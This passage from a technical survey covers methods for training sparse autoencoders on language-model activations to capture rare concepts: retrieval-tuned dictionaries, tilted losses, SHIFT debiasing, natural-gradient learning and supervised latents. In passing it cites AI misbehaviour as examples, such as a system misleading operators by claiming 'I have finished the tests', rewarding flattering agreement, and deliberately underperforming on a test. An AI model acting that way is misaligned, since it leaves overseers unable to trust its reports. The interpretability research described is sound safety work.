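*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2025) turns this kind of search into a training procedure. A researcher collects a small seed set, such as a few passages about the subject. A retrieval system then ranks the documents in a large corpus by how closely they resemble the seeds, and the researcher trains a general dictionary further on the highest-ranked text.

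Muhamed et al. (2024) call the result a Specialized Sparse Autoencoder. Drori's *Domain-specific SAEs* uses the same name for a residual dictionary. Muhamed et al. add no latents, so "retrieval-tuned dictionary" is a clearer term for theirs.

Retrieving training text costs little compared with having experts write or select it. WMDP, a set of 3,668 test questions about hazardous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to develop. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that indexing a web corpus takes about two hours on one GPU and costs $5, and the index can then be reused for any number of subjects. They estimate that training a dictionary for Gemma 2B from scratch costs about $200. Their method starts from such a dictionary, so it saves that money only if someone has already trained one.

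### Three ways to rank documents

The simplest method they tried, BM25, matches keywords. It treats the seeds as a query $q$ and gives each document $d$ a score, which in its standard form is

$$\mathrm{score}(q, d) = \sum_{w \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{n(w,d)\,(k+1)}{n(w,d) + k\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{\ell}\right)}.$$

Here $n(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. $\mathrm{IDF}(w)$ is larger for words found in fewer documents, so "neutrino" counts for more than "result". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and long documents don't score higher merely because they contain more words. BM25's weakness is that a passage about the same subject in different vocabulary scores close to zero.

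Dense retrieval compares texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each seed and each document into a vector, and the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the seed vectors rank first. Muhamed and colleagues used Contriever, a fairly small embedding model with about 100 million parameters.

The last method, TracIn, asks how much a document would help the dictionary itself. It takes the gradient of the dictionary's loss, which lists how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and computes

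$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z'),$$

where $z$ is a candidate passage and $z'$ is the seed set. One training step of size $\eta$ on $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$, which changes the loss on the seeds by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$. A high score therefore means that training on the candidate should improve the reconstruction of the seeds. Muhamed and colleagues first cut the corpus to 1% with BM25 or dense retrieval, then reranked what remained by this score.

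In principle, gradient reranking suits missing concepts. Take one token from a candidate and one from a seed, with activations $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ and reconstruction errors $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{e}'$. The gradient for decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is $-2f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{e}$, so the decoder's contribution to the score is

$$4\,(\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{e}') \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,f_i(\mathbf{x}').$$

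The sum is large when the two tokens activate the same latents and the dictionary makes the same error on both. Tokens that express a concept with no latent tend to share an error along that concept's direction, even if their wording differs. But if the two tokens share no active latents, the sum is zero however similar their errors are.

### The physics experiment

Muhamed and colleagues tested the methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2B, using a general dictionary of 16,384 latents trained on OpenWebText, a collection of about 8 million web documents. The methods are meant to retrieve text from the model's own pretraining corpus, but Gemma's is not public, so they retrieved from OpenWebText too. They started with 9,200 seed tokens from physics papers, which each method expanded about 1,500-fold, to 13.9 million tokens. They then trained the dictionary for 1,000 steps. With batches of 4,096 tokens,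 that would cover about 4 million tokens, less than a third of the retrieved text.

For comparison, they also trained the same general dictionary further on OpenWebText as a whole, which separates the effect of the chosen text from the effect of extra training. They put each dictionary's reconstructions into Gemma and measured Gemma's perplexity at L0 values from 60 to 140, averaging over three random starts. One test set contained 4.8 million tokens from the same collection of physics papers as the seeds. The other, which was out-of-distribution, contained 700,000 tokens of physics questions, explanations and worked problems written for training chat models.

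On the physics papers, the two reranked selections did best and were about equal. Dense retrieval alone was slightly worse, followed by BM25 alone, and OpenWebText as a whole did worst. The results appear only as curves, on a scale from 0.90 to 1.15 times the control's perplexity, which suggests that the gains were at most around 10%. The test papers may cover few topics, since all 4.8 million tokens come from five entries in the collection.

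On the questions and worked problems, dense retrieval still beat BM25, whose performance fell sharply. This is probably because keyword matching favours documents that share the papers' vocabulary, and a worked problem can cover the same physics in plainer language. Muhamed and colleagues did not plot BM25 with gradient reranking for this test, so it is unclear whether reranking corrects the weakness.

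Another run skipped retrieval and trained the dictionary repeatedly on the 9,200 seed tokens. If this run also lasted 1,000 steps, it went through the seeds about 445 times. The dictionary improved on other physics papers but got worse on the questions and problems. Physics papers share a layout of citations, equations and formal phrases, and a dictionary can lower its error on new papers by fitting that layout without learning more physics. Testing only on physics papers would therefore have missed the overfitting.

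Muhamed and colleagues repeated the experiment with toxic language, expanding 4,072 seed tokens to 5.25 million, and got a similar ranking. Dense retrieval with gradient reranking came first, followed by dense retrieval alone, BM25 with reranking, BM25 alone and the control. This time they tested only on text from the same source as the seeds.

Gradient reranking added little to dense retrieval in either experiment, so a researcher could reasonably leave it out. Neither experiment measured how much performance the tuned dictionaries lost on general text. The SAE Boost experiments in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) showed severe forgetting after fine-tuning on a billion tokens, but fine-tuning on 4 million tokens should do much less damage.

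### Counting rare tokens through the output logits

Perplexity is another average that rare concepts barely affect, so Muhamed and colleagues devised a test aimed at rare material. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$, which converts its final activations into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Applying the matrix to a latent's decoder direction,

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_i = \mathbf{W}_U\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

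gives a rough list of the tokens that the latent makes the model more likely to produce, a technique called the logit lens. For each latent, they kept the ten tokens with the highest scores. They then grouped the tokens in the physics papers by frequency and counted what share of each group appeared in at least one latent's top ten.

At an L0 of 100, the dictionary trained on text found by dense retrieval covered a clearly higher share of the rare tokens than the control, which was trained the same way on different text. Many of the additional tokens were physics terms, and the toxicity experiment gave a similar result. This is the paper's most direct evidence that retrieval helps with rare material.

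However, rare tokens are an imperfect proxy for rare concepts. An AI system might mislead its operators by writing "I have finished the tests", which contains only common words. Some rare tokens are fragments of surnames or pieces of equation formatting that nobody wants a latent for. Words with several meanings are also a problem, because a top-ten list containing "charm" could belong to a latent for quarks or for personality.

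The test also uses only decoder directions, so a latent that never activates on physics text could still count as covering a physics token. Drori, working on the same layer of the same model with a similar amount of text, found that fine-tuning left the encoders almost unchanged. If the same happened here, a small shift in a decoder direction could bring a physics term into the top ten while the latent still activated on the same passages as before.

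The latents that the paper describes are consistent with this possibility. Muhamed and colleagues list explanations for six latents from the general dictionary that were active on the physics papers, and for seven from the retrieval-tuned one. Four have nearly the same explanation in both: the digit 0 in citations, mathematical notation, commas in technical prose, and abbreviated references. Two others changed, one from punctuation to the word "by" before a variable, and the other from noun phrases to digits. The seventh responds to academic writing about physics and science education. None of the seven represents a rare concept in physics, but the sample is too small to rule out rarer latents elsewhere in the dictionary.

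Retrieval also did not make the latents easier to explain. With the ordinary training loss, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations predicted the activity of the retrieval-tuned latents on new passages no better than that of the control's latents.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The paper's main result comes from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its accuracy was 61.9% overall and 24.4% on the group where it did worst.

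To repair the classifier, they used SHIFT, which Sam Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024. SHIFT estimates which latents influence the classifier's answers, then sets those unrelated to the task to zero. The classifier can then be retrained on the original biased data without access to the removed latents.

Muhamed and colleagues compared general dictionaries of 32,768 latents, trained on 2 billion tokens of the Pile, with versions tuned on retrieved text. The Pile is also Pythia's pretraining corpus. For the tuning data, they used five biographies as seeds and dense retrieval to find 8 million tokens of similar text in the Pile. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. Gender accuracy scores the classifier's answers against gender instead of profession, so 50% is ideal.

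| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, general dictionaries | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, retrieval-tuned dictionaries | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| SHIFT and retraining, general | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining, retrieval-tuned | 93.4% | 51.9% | 89.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

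The tuned dictionaries raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points before retraining, the figure given in the paper's abstract, but their advantage fell to half a point after retraining. Retraining needs no new labels and fits only a linear classifier, so anyone using the method would probably do it. The half-point figure is therefore the better guide to the practical benefit.

SHIFT normally relies on a person to read each latent's top examples and decide whether it is relevant. Muhamed and colleagues instead ranked the latents by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, tried removing between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. This requires biographies in which gender and profession are not correlated, with labels for both. Anyone who has that data can train on it directly, which gave better worst-group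 accuracy than any version of SHIFT, as the last row of the table shows.

Automatic selection may still be acceptable for ranking dictionaries. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) computed SHIFT scores with and without a language model filtering the latents, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81. But the comparison in the table may not have used the same selection method throughout. The general dictionaries' 88.5% and 76.0% are identical to the results Marks's team published after removing 55 hand-picked latents. If Muhamed and colleagues reused those results, the 12.5 points reflect a difference in selection as well as in dictionaries.

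This experiment also lacks a control for the extra training, unlike the physics experiment. Tuning general dictionaries on 8 million random tokens from the Pile would have provided one. A control is most needed in a further test, where the researchers kept only 4,096 latents from each general dictionary to imitate one that lacks relevant concepts. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%, or 57.1% with retraining. Tuning these smaller dictionaries on the retrieved text raised the figures to 78.8% and 88.5%, respectively. But the remaining latents had learned to work alongside the removed ones, so training on almost any text might have restored much of the lost accuracy.

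Muhamed and colleagues attribute the improvement to additional relevant latents. On the biographies, 908 latents were active above a small threshold in the tuned dictionaries, compared with 602 in the general ones. Many of the newly active latents that influenced the classifier responded to gendered pronouns and names, and others to nursing or academia. These latents may be useful, but "she" is one of the most common words in English, so the study provides evidence about adapting a dictionary to biographies but only weak evidence about capturing rare concepts.

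### Deleting gendered words instead

A simpler approach that uses no dictionary works about as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and then training an ordinary linear classifier on the biased data. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, accuracy was 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% for the worst group. With activations from layer 4, the layer used in the original SHIFT study, overall accuracy was only 86.5%.

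The post also attributes much of SHIFT's success on this task to erasing particular words, which a text filter can do with almost no compute. Of the 55 latents in the original study, ten came from a dictionary for the model's embeddings, which represent individual tokens before the model has processed their context. Removing only those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 76.0% from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 58.5%.

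Marks says the word-deletion result makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks. He still sees value in the method because it can remove a known spurious cue without labelled data that isolates the cue, which few other techniques can do. This argument supports SHIFT with human judgement but not the version in the retrieval study, which used the kind of data Marks assumes is missing to choose latents.

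A better test would use a cue that a list of words can't capture. For example, a classifier might reward an assistant for agreeing with the user when it should reward correct answers. Five examples of flattering agreement could serve as seeds, and the comparison would show whether retrieval helps with a concept that depends on context.

### What the seeds leave out

Retrieval raises the frequency of whatever resembles the seeds. If a corpus has $N$ tokens, the researcher retrieves $M$ of them, and the retrieved text contains a share $r$ of a concept's occurrences, then the concept's frequency changes from $p$ to

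$$p_{\text{retrieved}} = r\,p\,\frac{N}{M}.$$

OpenWebText has roughly 9 billion tokens, so the 13.9 million retrieved tokens are about one in 650. A concept found on one token in 10 million would occur about 900 times in the whole corpus. If retrieval found every occurrence, the concept would appear on about one in 15,000 retrieved tokens. That is close to the cut-off frequency for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, which is one divided by the number of latents. If retrieval found a tenth of the occurrences, the frequency would be about one in 150,000, well below the cut-off. If it found fewer than one in 650, the concept would be rarer in the retrieved text than in the full corpus.

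The seeds largely determine $r$. Muhamed and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence physics seed that contains only common terms such as "energy" and "force". The top-ranked documents would then probably be introductory physics, and material on an obscure particle or an unusual experimental method might never appear. The researchers recommend choosing seeds carefully and checking that the retrieved text is varied and relevant. They did not measure how much the results change with different seeds, so their work doesn't show how careful a user needs to be.

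The rule for combining a passage's similarities to several seeds can also exclude a subtopic. Suppose one seed is about optics and another is about nuclear physics. A passage on nuclear decay might have a similarity of 0.8 to the nuclear seed and 0.1 to the optics seed, while a general passage about science has 0.5 to both. Ranking by average similarity puts the general passage first (0.5 against 0.45), but ranking by similarity to the closest seed puts the nuclear passage first (0.8 against 0.5). *FineScope* (2025), which selects text for adapting language models to a domain, uses the closest-seed rule because a small seed set may cover several subtopics.

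*FineScope* measures similarity with a dictionary's latents instead of an ordinary embedding model. This works poorly for concepts the dictionary lacks, as does using a dictionary to guide synthetic text generation. A separate embedding model such as Contriever doesn't depend on which concepts the dictionary contains, but it may have trouble with subjects that were rare in its own training text.

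No ranking rule can make up for a subtopic that has no seed example. A researcher looking for deception might supply examples of lying about facts, and retrieval could then return plenty of text about fraud and false testimony but little about deliberately performing badly on a test. Someone checking the retrieved text would notice that gap only if they already thought to look for it. Even a concept that is retrieved may remain uncommon in the retrieved text, and ordinary training still favours more frequent concepts, so Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss.

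## Weighting the training loss toward rare or badly reconstructed inputs

Ordinary training minimises the average of the losses on individual tokens. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average with a tilted loss, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) developed for machine learning in general in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*. For $N$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, it is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right).$$

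The tilt $t$ controls how much the largest losses dominate. The formula approaches the ordinary average as $t$ approaches zero, and the largest single loss as $t$ grows.

During training, the tilt changes how much each example counts. The gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the examples' own gradients, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}.$$

Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 5. At $t = 1$, the exponentials are about 2.72 for each of the nine and 148.4 for the tenth. The mean of all ten is 17.29, and its logarithm is 2.85. The tenth example contributes 148.4 of the total of 172.9.

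| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Tenth example's share of the gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 1.40 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 14% |
| 1 | 2.85 | 86% |
| 10 | 4.77 | almost 100% |
| No upper limit | approaches 5 | approaches 100% |

Li and colleagues proved that raising $t$ never increases the largest loss at the solution and never decreases the average loss. Their proof covers generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, but not sparse autoencoders.

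The effect of $t$ depends on the scale of the losses, because multiplying every loss by ten changes the weights in the same way as multiplying $t$ by ten. If two losses differ by 0.02, a tilt of $t = 500$ gives the larger one about 22,000 times the weight of the smaller.

High tilts also cause numerical trouble. A standard double-precision number overflows a little above $e^{709}$, so a computer cannot evaluate $e^{tL}$ directly when $t$ is a billion and $L$ is 1. Subtracting the largest loss first avoids this:

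$$\tilde{L}(t) = L_{\max} + \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{t(L_i - L_{\max})}\right).$$

Muhamed and colleagues list numerical instability, slower convergence and the compute needed for the exponentials as drawbacks. The exponentials should take little compute next to a dictionary's matrix multiplications. A bigger problem is that most of each batch stops contributing. In the example at $t = 1$, the weights are so uneven that ten examples average out noise about as well as 1.35 equally weighted ones. Li and colleagues needed at most twice the usual number of training steps, but the highest tilt they tried was 200.

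### Training on the worst token in each batch

Muhamed and colleagues first trained two dictionaries from scratch on TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter language model that generates simple children's stories. Each dictionary had 64 latents, of which 16 were active on an average token. One used the ordinary loss. The other used a tilt of a billion, so in practice each update depended on the worst example in a batch of 64.

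The tilted dictionary had a lower maximum error than the ordinary dictionary and a slightly higher average error. Its errors on rare tokens were lower and varied less. Its decoder directions were also more spread out, and describing their variation took 40 principal components instead of 21. Muhamed and colleagues interpret this as wider coverage of concepts, although random directions would be spread out too.

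They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how varied the text that activated each latent was. The tilted dictionary had more latents at both extremes, but these did not always represent rare concepts. One broad latent responded to children's stories and simple narratives, which describes the whole dataset, and one narrow latent responded to the word "an" when it introduced something new.

A lower error on rare tokens is weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the concepts behind them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several designs on artificial activations built from known features. Two dictionaries explained almost the same share of the variance (89.7% and 89.1%), but the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for one and 0.49 for the other.

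The second experiment fine-tuned the general Gemma dictionary on the physics text found by dense retrieval, with tilts of 500 and a billion. Muhamed and colleagues again used the logit lens to see which tokens the latents promoted. Rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens covered by the tilted dictionaries, and the share grew with the tilt. But the researchers scaled each dictionary's total coverage to 1, so the comparison leaves out how many tokens each one covered. For example, a tilted dictionary that covers 600 tokens, 240 of them rare (40%), has a higher share than an ordinary one that covers 1,000, 300 of them rare (30%), even though it covers fewer rare tokens.

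Tilting also produced some latents that were active on much more of the physics text, while many others became less active. Of the first ten latents in each dictionary, seven were active on the physics papers after ordinary fine-tuning and four after fine-tuning with a tilt of 500. All four had close counterparts in the general dictionary and responded to citation digits, notation or punctuation. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the inactive latents may represent rare concepts missing from the test papers, but latents that had stopped working would also be inactive.

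Explanations of the tilted latents predicted their activity on new passages better than explanations of latents from the control or from ordinary fine-tuning did for theirs. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to the tilted latents being coarser, and a coarse latent, such as one for commas in technical prose, is easy to describe. The better score is therefore weak evidence that tilting helps capture rare concepts, which usually need narrow latents. The tilted dictionaries matched the ordinary retrieval-tuned one on perplexity only at L0 values of 85 to 100 for physics and 100 to 140 for toxic language, and their reconstructions were worse outside those ranges.

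The paper also gives a theoretical argument that tilting makes latents more interpretable, because it shortens the code needed to record which ones are active. The argument assumes that tilting makes latents slightly more active on a large group of inputs and much less active on a small group. In the paper's example, the probability that a latent is active rises from 0.10 to 0.12 on 900 inputs and falls from 0.5 to 0.1 on 100 others. This shortens the code by 0.531 bits per input on the small group. The paper gives the increase on the large group as 0.031 bits per input, for a net reduction of 25.2 bits per latent, but the correct increase is 0.060 bits. The code therefore grows by 54.3 bits on the large group and shrinks by 53.1 bits on the small group, so tilting makes it about 1.2 bits longer per latent in this example.

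### What a high loss can mean

Tilting helps with rare concepts only if they produce unusually high losses, and many other things also produce high losses. The squared error grows with the square of the activations' length, so if a dictionary leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained on two tokens with activations of length 10 and 20, the reconstruction losses are 20 and 80. Even at $t = 1$, the second token gets nearly all the weight, though the dictionary reconstructs both equally well in relative terms. Dividing each error by the squared length of the activations would remove this effect. Corrupted text and odd formatting can also be hard to reconstruct, and learning them doesn't help find dangerous concepts.

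The loss that Muhamed and colleagues tilted includes the sparsity penalty. A token can therefore have the highest loss in its batch because it activates many latents strongly, even if its reconstruction is good.

A rare concept may hardly raise the loss. If it has strength 1 and no latent, it adds at most 1 to the squared error, which would not make a token stand out on a layer where ordinary tokens have losses between 10 and 30. Concepts that existing latents partly reconstruct add even less.

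Li and colleagues used the same formula with a negative tilt to ignore examples with high losses. In one experiment, they predicted the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40% of the training answers with random numbers. Ordinary training gave an error of 2.83 on clean test data. A tilt of −2 reduced it to 1.10, close to the 1.07 from training on the clean examples alone. A positive tilt would have given the random answers more weight. Whoever chooses the sign of $t$ must therefore decide in advance whether the examples with the highest losses are valuable or corrupt. In a dictionary's training text, they are probably a mixture of both.

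Batch size also limits tilting. In a batch of $N$ tokens, the weight of one token can rise from $1/N$ to at most 1, so tilting can increase a concept's influence at most $N$-fold. A concept found on one token in 10 million appears in about one of every 2,400 batches of 4,096 tokens. Even if it always had the highest loss in its batch, it would control only one update in 2,400, but the physics dictionaries trained for only 1,000 steps. Tilting therefore still needs retrieval or another method to make the concept common enough in the training text.

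### Weighting by loss, frequency or importance

Weighting by loss is practical because it needs only the loss itself. Weighting by frequency would address rarity more directly. If errors on a concept of frequency $p$ counted $1/p$ times, the average saving from a dedicated latent would change from $p(a - \lambda/2)^2$ to $(a - \lambda/2)^2$, so a rare concept would save as much as a common one of the same strength. But setting these weights requires knowing which tokens express each concept, which is what the dictionary is supposed to discover. Word frequency could be a substitute, but rare words are an imperfect guide to rare concepts, as in the logit-lens test.

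Weighting by importance means a person decides which inputs matter. Multiplying the loss on bioweapons text by 1,000 gives the same average gradient as repeating that text 1,000 times, so it has the same benefits and side effects as changing the data mix.

There is one difference if the weight $m$ applies only to the reconstruction error and not to the sparsity penalty. On a token that expresses the concept, the loss becomes

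$$m(a - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

and the best activation is $f = a - \lambda/(2m)$. Any concept stronger than $\lambda/(2m)$ can then earn a latent. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a weight of 10 lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01. Weighting the error alone can therefore help with weak concepts as well as rare ones, which repeating the text cannot do.

Li and colleagues also describe a two-level version of their loss, which sorts examples into groups and applies one tilt within each group and another between groups. A negative tilt within groups reduces the influence of noisy examples, while a positive tilt between groups gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. For a dictionary, the groups could be subjects such as virology and network security, but someone would have to choose them.

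*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) weights the components of the activations instead of the examples, giving more weight to components with higher variance. The paper uses high variance as a rough sign that a component tracks a single concept. On Pythia-160M, this weighting raised the average explanation score by 3.8 percentage points, with gains from 0.8 to 6.9 points across the model's 12 layers. The method is unlikely to help with rare concepts. A concept that is present with frequency $p$, and has strength $a$ when present and zero otherwise, contributes variance $p(1-p)a^2$ along its direction, so weighting by variance tends to favour common concepts.

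### Dividing out a latent's frequency

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, from October 2026, leaves the examples' weights alone and changes the size of the updates. Take one concept that is active with probability $\rho$ and does not overlap with others, and let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the difference between its latent's decoder direction and the best one. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

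$$\frac{d\boldsymbol{\delta}}{d\tau} = -\eta\rho\,\boldsymbol{\delta}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\delta}(\tau) = e^{-\eta\rho\tau}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}(0),$$

where $\tau$ is training time. A concept found on one token in 10 million therefore takes 10,000 times as long to learn as one found on one token in 1,000. The natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's probability distribution, divides the update by $\rho$. The error then shrinks as $e^{-\eta\tau}$, however rare the concept is.

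With many latents, a matrix $\mathbf{E}$ replaces $\rho$. Its diagonal entries are the latents' frequencies, and its other entries are how often each pair is active together. The correction multiplies the update by the inverse of a second matrix, $\mathbf{E}_p$, which contains the same quantities computed from the latents' reference probabilities before the latest round of inference. The theorem assumes a linear decoder with Gaussian noise and holds the batch, the inferred activations and the reference probabilities fixed. If $\mathbf{E}_p = \mathbf{E}$ and the matrix is invertible, every decoder error shrinks at the same rate. Without the correction, the error in the slowest direction takes at least $\rho_{\max}/\rho_{\min}$ times as long to shrink as the error in the fastest.

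In real training, the two matrices differ and the inferred activations keep changing. The researchers show that the correction degrades gradually. If $\mathbf{E}$ stays within a fraction $\epsilon$ of $\mathbf{E}_p$, the error, suitably measured, still shrinks at a rate of at least $\eta(1 - \epsilon)$.

Adam, the standard optimiser for dictionaries, corrects part of the imbalance by dividing each update by the typical size of recent gradients. In a simplified setting with known activations, the researchers prove that the remaining gap is at least the square root of the original, so a 10,000-fold difference in frequency would still leave at least a 100-fold difference in learning speed.

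The theorem has two limits. It describes how fast the decoder approaches the best one for the current batch, and a batch that does not contain a concept provides no information about that concept's direction. Equalising the speed also does not change the minimum of the loss. If a dictionary has too few latents for every concept, it still minimises the loss by covering the common ones, whereas weighting the loss changes which concepts are worth covering.

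### Rare features in synthetic data

Testing the correction requires data in which the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations of 768 numbers built from 16,384 known feature directions. For each example, the program draws a set of active features, scales each one's direction by a random strength, and adds the results. The features' base frequencies follow a version of Zipf's law, from 40% of examples down to 0.05%, and an average of 34 features are active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and most belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

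In the experiments on BeFOND, the natural-gradient method, each dictionary had 16,384 latents, one for every true feature. Latents were matched to features by direction, and each latent's F1 measures how well it detected its feature. The rare score is the average F1 for the least frequent quarter of the features.

Their comparison includes several other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch. Matryoshka dictionaries must also reconstruct the activations using only their first few latents, so those latents tend to represent general concepts. Matching Pursuit chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

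| Method | Rare F1 | Dead latents, out of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.524 | 149 |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 0.726 | 570 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.824 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.846 | 495 |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | fewer than 1 |

The scores are averages over three random starts, except for the modified Matryoshka dictionary, which had one. BeFOND did best by a clear margin, but correcting for frequency helps much less than its lead over BatchTopK suggests, since Matching Pursuit reached 0.824 without any such correction. The modified Matryoshka recipe periodically replaced inactive latents with new ones pointing along current reconstruction errors, and also changed the sparsity and the learning-rate schedule. A similar revision of BatchTopK let every latent activate on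 its strongest example in each batch, so rare latents kept receiving updates. Its rare score was 0.585, almost double that of the original BatchTopK.

BeFOND also differs from these designs in how it finds the active latents. Instead of using an encoder, it adjusts the latents' probabilities over several steps in which overlapping latents suppress one another. To separate the effect of this inference method from that of the learning rule, the researchers trained two versions that learned with ordinary gradients, one of which kept natural-gradient inference. With natural gradients for both inference and learning, the rare score reached 0.280 after 1,000 updates, higher than either comparison version reached after 100,000. The learning rule therefore seems to matter a great deal, but the versions used different settings, and neither comparison version used Adam's partial correction.

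The benchmark's rare features are also not very rare. Training used about 200 million examples, so a feature with a frequency of 0.05% appeared roughly 100,000 times, whereas a concept found on one token in 10 million would have appeared 20 times. Even the rarest features were about eight times as frequent as one divided by the number of latents, which was the approximate cut-off in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

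Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend only 4,096 latents for their benchmark, because dictionaries for language models probably always have fewer latents than the model has features. At that size, BeFOND's latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to their matched features, compared with 0.76 for ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries. With 16,384 latents, the figures were 0.90 and 0.58. The researchers did not report a rare score for the smaller dictionaries, which would have shown whether the correction helps when there are too few latents for every concept. The data is also constructed so that the linear representation hypothesis holds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a design that fails it is unlikely to work on a language model but one that passes may still not work there.

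### Results on Gemma

The researchers trained BeFOND and several other designs on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens for each. When the designs had 524,000 latents, the best single BeFOND latent classified text correctly 78.9% of the time, averaged over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka. The RAVEL test changes latents to alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, and checks that other facts stay the same. BeFOND scored 0.827 on this test, and BatchTopK scored 0.748.

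These differences are large enough to take seriously. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated common tests five times on a fixed dictionary for the same layer. Both scores were among the most repeatable, and a difference of more than 0.004 between two single runs was unlikely to come from randomness in the test. Chanin also co-wrote the BeFOND and SynthSAEBench papers, so an evaluation by another group would be useful.

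BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data. In that time, BatchTopK could have trained on 600 to 700 million tokens. More data might not have closed the gap, since Gemma Scope's dictionary of the same size was trained on 8 billion tokens and scored 77.4% and 0.756 on the two tests. Neither test measures rare concepts separately from common ones, so the improvement on Gemma could come entirely from better inference on common concepts.

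## Tying latents to labelled concepts

Changing the data, the weights or the learning rule still leaves concept discovery unsupervised. Someone with labelled examples of a concept can instead reserve one latent for it and train that latent to follow the label. The other latents can still learn whatever best reconstructs the activations.

### How a label enters the loss

Let latent 1 be the supervised latent, with a value $f_1$ between 0 and 1, and let the label $y$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A common way to make the latent follow the label is the binary cross-entropy

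$$\ell(f_1, y) = -y \log f_1 - (1-y)\log(1-f_1),$$

which is close to zero when $f_1$ matches $y$ and grows without limit when $f_1$ is confidently wrong. The whole loss for one token is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\| + m\,\mu\,\ell(f_1, y),$$

where $m$ is 1 if the token has a label and 0 if it has none, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the label term. Suppose that a token has a reconstruction error of 4, a sparsity penalty of 0.6 and $f_1 = 0.3$, and that $\mu = 1$.

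| Token | Reconstruction | Sparsity | Label term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, concept present | 4 | 0.6 | $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$ | 5.80 |
| Labelled, concept absent | 4 | 0.6 | $-\log 0.7 = 0.36$ | 4.96 |
| Unlabelled | 4 | 0.6 | none | 4.60 |

The label term pushes $f_1$ up on the first token and down on the second. On the unlabelled token, $f_1$ changes only if that helps reconstruction or sparsity. If a researcher treated every unlabelled token as a negative example by giving it a label of 0, any unnoticed examples of the concept would train the latent to stay inactive when the concept appears.

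The label term depends on the encoder but not on the decoder. If $f_1$ is a sigmoid of $\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_1$, the label term on its own is logistic regression, which is an ordinary linear probe. The decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_1$ learns only from the other two terms. If $f_1$ followed the label perfectly and no other latent covered the concept, the direction with the lowest reconstruction error would be

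$$\mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid y=0],$$

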